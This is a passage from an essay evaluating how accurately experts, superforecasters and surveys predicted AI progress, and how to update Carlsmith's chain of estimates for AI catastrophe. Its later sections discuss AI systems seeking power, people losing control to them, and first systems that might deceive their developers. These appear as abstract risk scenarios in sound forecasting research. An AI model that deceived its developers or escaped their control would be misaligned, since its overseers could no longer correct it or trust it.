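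| Probability given to what happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters were more so. But the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

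Forecasts about climate technology help explain how the experts could do better than the superforecasters on AI but not overall. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Experts may tend to expect a lot from their own field, but two fields are too few to establish that.

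Participants outperformed a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and such formulas do well on both. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change formula and no evidence that they beat the trend formula.

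### A famous problem, 24 years early

A forecast from the ESPAI survey of AI researchers was further off. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2050, the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks. In the next survey, from December 2024, the median date was about 2054.

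In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, though formal validation could take several years. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that is also a Millennium Prize problem. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

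The survey's wording is stricter than these headlines. It requires an AI system, given a list of famous problems, to solve one "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided the approach, at least until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The Riemann proof alone therefore does not strictly meet the condition.

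The wording is looser in another respect, because the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory tried. A company whose AI needed a mathematician's help for part of the Riemann proof is probably within a year of building one that can solve some problem on the list without help. Even if that takes several years, the forecast date will have been about two decades too late.

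An event well before its even-odds date does not by itself show that a forecast was bad. If the researchers had expected the same chance of success every year, a 27-year wait for even odds would imply this probability of success within three years:

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%.

Even a well-calibrated survey of 39 tasks should have a few outcomes that unlikely, and people tend to talk about the most dramatic one. An earlier ESPAI survey, which asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones in 2016, looked better in hindsight. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT's release, judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Some milestones had come early, but machines still could not fold laundry or win at the video game Angry Birds.

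### Forecasts made since 2024

More recent forecasters had seen ChatGPT and its successors, so they had less excuse for missing the trend. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

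| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

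Todd's two benchmark forecasts were already more optimistic than most. Todd attributes the errors partly to AI progress speeding up in 2024. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and other forecasters, came closer. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario, which many readers had considered extreme. But it projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

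Forecasters did better over a single year, which leaves less time for faster progress than expected to add up to a large error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also right about RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but their forecasts were too low by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking, and by about 13 on a test of simple computer use.

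Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the LEAP panel raised its ratings of AI's likely importance in 2040. Members used a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

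Those higher expectations may also have been too low. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

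The panel's median dates for AGI, 2050 and 2047, sound earlier than they are, because they assume that it arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the medians gives roughly these probabilities without the assumption:

| By | Experts' probability if AGI arrives this century | Multiplied by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

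The experts therefore give even odds for a date somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Using "50% by 2050" for the first claim in a chain would overstate their probability for that date.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who had long expected AGI to arrive early, also revised their dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Until then even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace a company's human researchers before 2029. In November 2026 all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their new date is itself a forecast, and the estimate that prompted it was uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

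### How much evidence these misses contain

One surprise about the pace of AI makes many forecasts wrong at once, because more computing power and better training raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading comprehension together. The misses are therefore not independent evidence.

The four AI results from the XPT show how much this matters. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply this chance of all four:

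0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 32,000.

If the four events were independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500, and the results would favour their view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the chance of all four events happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold. If the outcomes depended on one another as strongly as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then still favour the experts, but only modestly, by less than 4 to 1.

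A review done before the forecasts' deadline, like Todd's in October, also reveals overly pessimistic forecasts sooner than overly optimistic ones. If AI reaches 94% on a benchmark in September, a forecast of 32% by December is already wrong, but a forecast of 99% could still prove right. This timing effect can't explain the size of the misses on FrontierMath or revenue, but it is a reason to wait before ranking forecasters by optimism.

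People were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. In the example Carlini gives, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore show before 2027 that the group was badly calibrated.

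### From capabilities to misalignment

A forecaster who was right about the pace of AI may deserve more trust on when APS systems will arrive, but not necessarily on whether such systems will seek power or whether people could stop them. Those questions depend on how training shapes an AI's goals and on how companies and governments respond.

Most forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities, but Todd notes that they correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Someone who had predicted every benchmark score correctly, but inferred large economic effects from them, would have forecast the economy less accurately than these forecasters did.

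So far, the XPT gives little help in deciding whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero. However, the accuracy scores are noisy because they rest on only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and this makes a real connection harder to detect.

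Near-term questions may not separate the two sides. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes much more agreement about AI's near future than about its risks. Karger and colleagues likewise found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong.

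Kokotajlo and Thorstad, who both reviewed Carlsmith's report, nearly agreed on timelines but disagreed enormously about the overall risk. If APS systems arrived tomorrow, their timeline forecasts would score almost equally well.

Nobody has good data on how accurate forecasts are over the time horizons that matter for transformative AI. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Muehlhauser, which found no good evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions, which linked claims require, among those where their skill is still unproven.

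### Experts or superforecasters

The argument for relying on AI experts is that they understand the technology. A superforecaster can start an election forecast from hundreds of past elections, but AI offers few comparable cases, so understanding how the systems work should matter more. One superforecaster in the XPT later wrote that many of the others had dismissed recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. That was a sensible starting point after decades of missed predictions, but it failed when the technology changed. The experts' better results on AI questions are consistent with this explanation.

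Defenders of the superforecasters reply that the experts were self-selected, because people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study AI risk and to spend months in a tournament about it. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters), so those who stayed may have been unusual even among experts. Participants with high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, where knowledge of AI doesn't help. This suggests that part of their worry comes from a general sense that the world is fragile.

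The later links also depend on much besides AI. Whether a failure grows into a permanent loss of control depends on armies, regulators and rival governments, and superforecasters have a track record on questions about those. However, that record comes mostly from forecasts of events within two years, and an AI takeover has no precedent on which to base a forecast. Several participants also complained that the tournament had not been strict about who counted as a superforecaster.

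AI experts and superforecasters could each be right about some links in the chain and wrong about others. The record is a reason to lean towards AI experts on the first link, especially the more bullish ones. It doesn't favour any group on disempowerment, since no group has had a comparable forecast tested. An analyst could take each link's probability from a different group, but would need to ask the second group to assume that the first group's AI exists. Otherwise, superforecasters who picture a weaker system will give a lower chance of disempowerment for reasons unrelated to politics.

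### When an early link comes true

Carlsmith's first link may soon be settled, or may already be. AI's results in mathematics satisfy a generous reading of the capability part of the APS definition, but the definition has no official test. Someone who is 90% sure that the link is true can put 90% in place of Carlsmith's 65%. Someone who is certain can drop the link by dividing the product by its probability:

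5.1% / 0.65 ≈ 8%.

The same division works for each further link. The table compares Carlsmith's 2021 numbers with the superforecasters' final medians from 2023 for the same links. Multiplying the medians gives only a rough guide to what a typical superforecaster believes.

| Links known to be true | Carlsmith's remaining product | Superforecasters' remaining product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.2% |
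| Timelines | 8% | 0.3% |
| Timelines and incentives | 10% | 0.3% |
| The first three | 25% | 0.5% |
| The first four | 38% | 2% |
| The first five | 95% | 40% |

Confirming the first two links would only double Carlsmith's estimate and would hardly change the superforecasters', because both already thought these links likely. It also wouldn't narrow the gap between them much. Carlsmith's estimate would rise more if alignment were proven difficult, and the superforecasters' would rise more after a trillion-dollar failure.

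Division is only the first step, because it uses the bare fact that the link is true. Carlsmith's later probabilities are averages over every way that APS systems might arrive by 2070. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had given a 40% chance to arrival before 2035 if they arrive at all, and put the remaining links at 14% after an early arrival and 4% after a late one. These figures agree with his 8%:

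0.4 × 14% + 0.6 × 4% = 8%.

If the systems then arrive in 2027, his estimate should be 14%. Early arrival could be more dangerous because companies and governments would have had less time to prepare. Another, simpler reason is that systems built in 2027 would have 43 years to cause a catastrophe before the chain's deadline, compared with five for systems built in 2065.

How the link came true also matters. If the first APS systems turn out to be easy to monitor and correct, and such systems are half as likely in worlds heading for catastrophe as in other worlds, that evidence halves the odds of catastrophe from 0.163 (a probability of 14%) to 0.081 (7.5%). His estimate would then be slightly below the original 8%, because the evidence about control would more than offset the evidence about timing. If the first systems instead deceived their developers, the odds would rise.

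People who update after the event can easily justify keeping whatever number they held before. They could avoid this by writing down in advance what they would believe after an early arrival, a late one, or a failed safety test. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did something like this when they considered whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities in AI by 2030. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics thought this only about 1% likely, but said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, so others can now check whether they update as they said they would.
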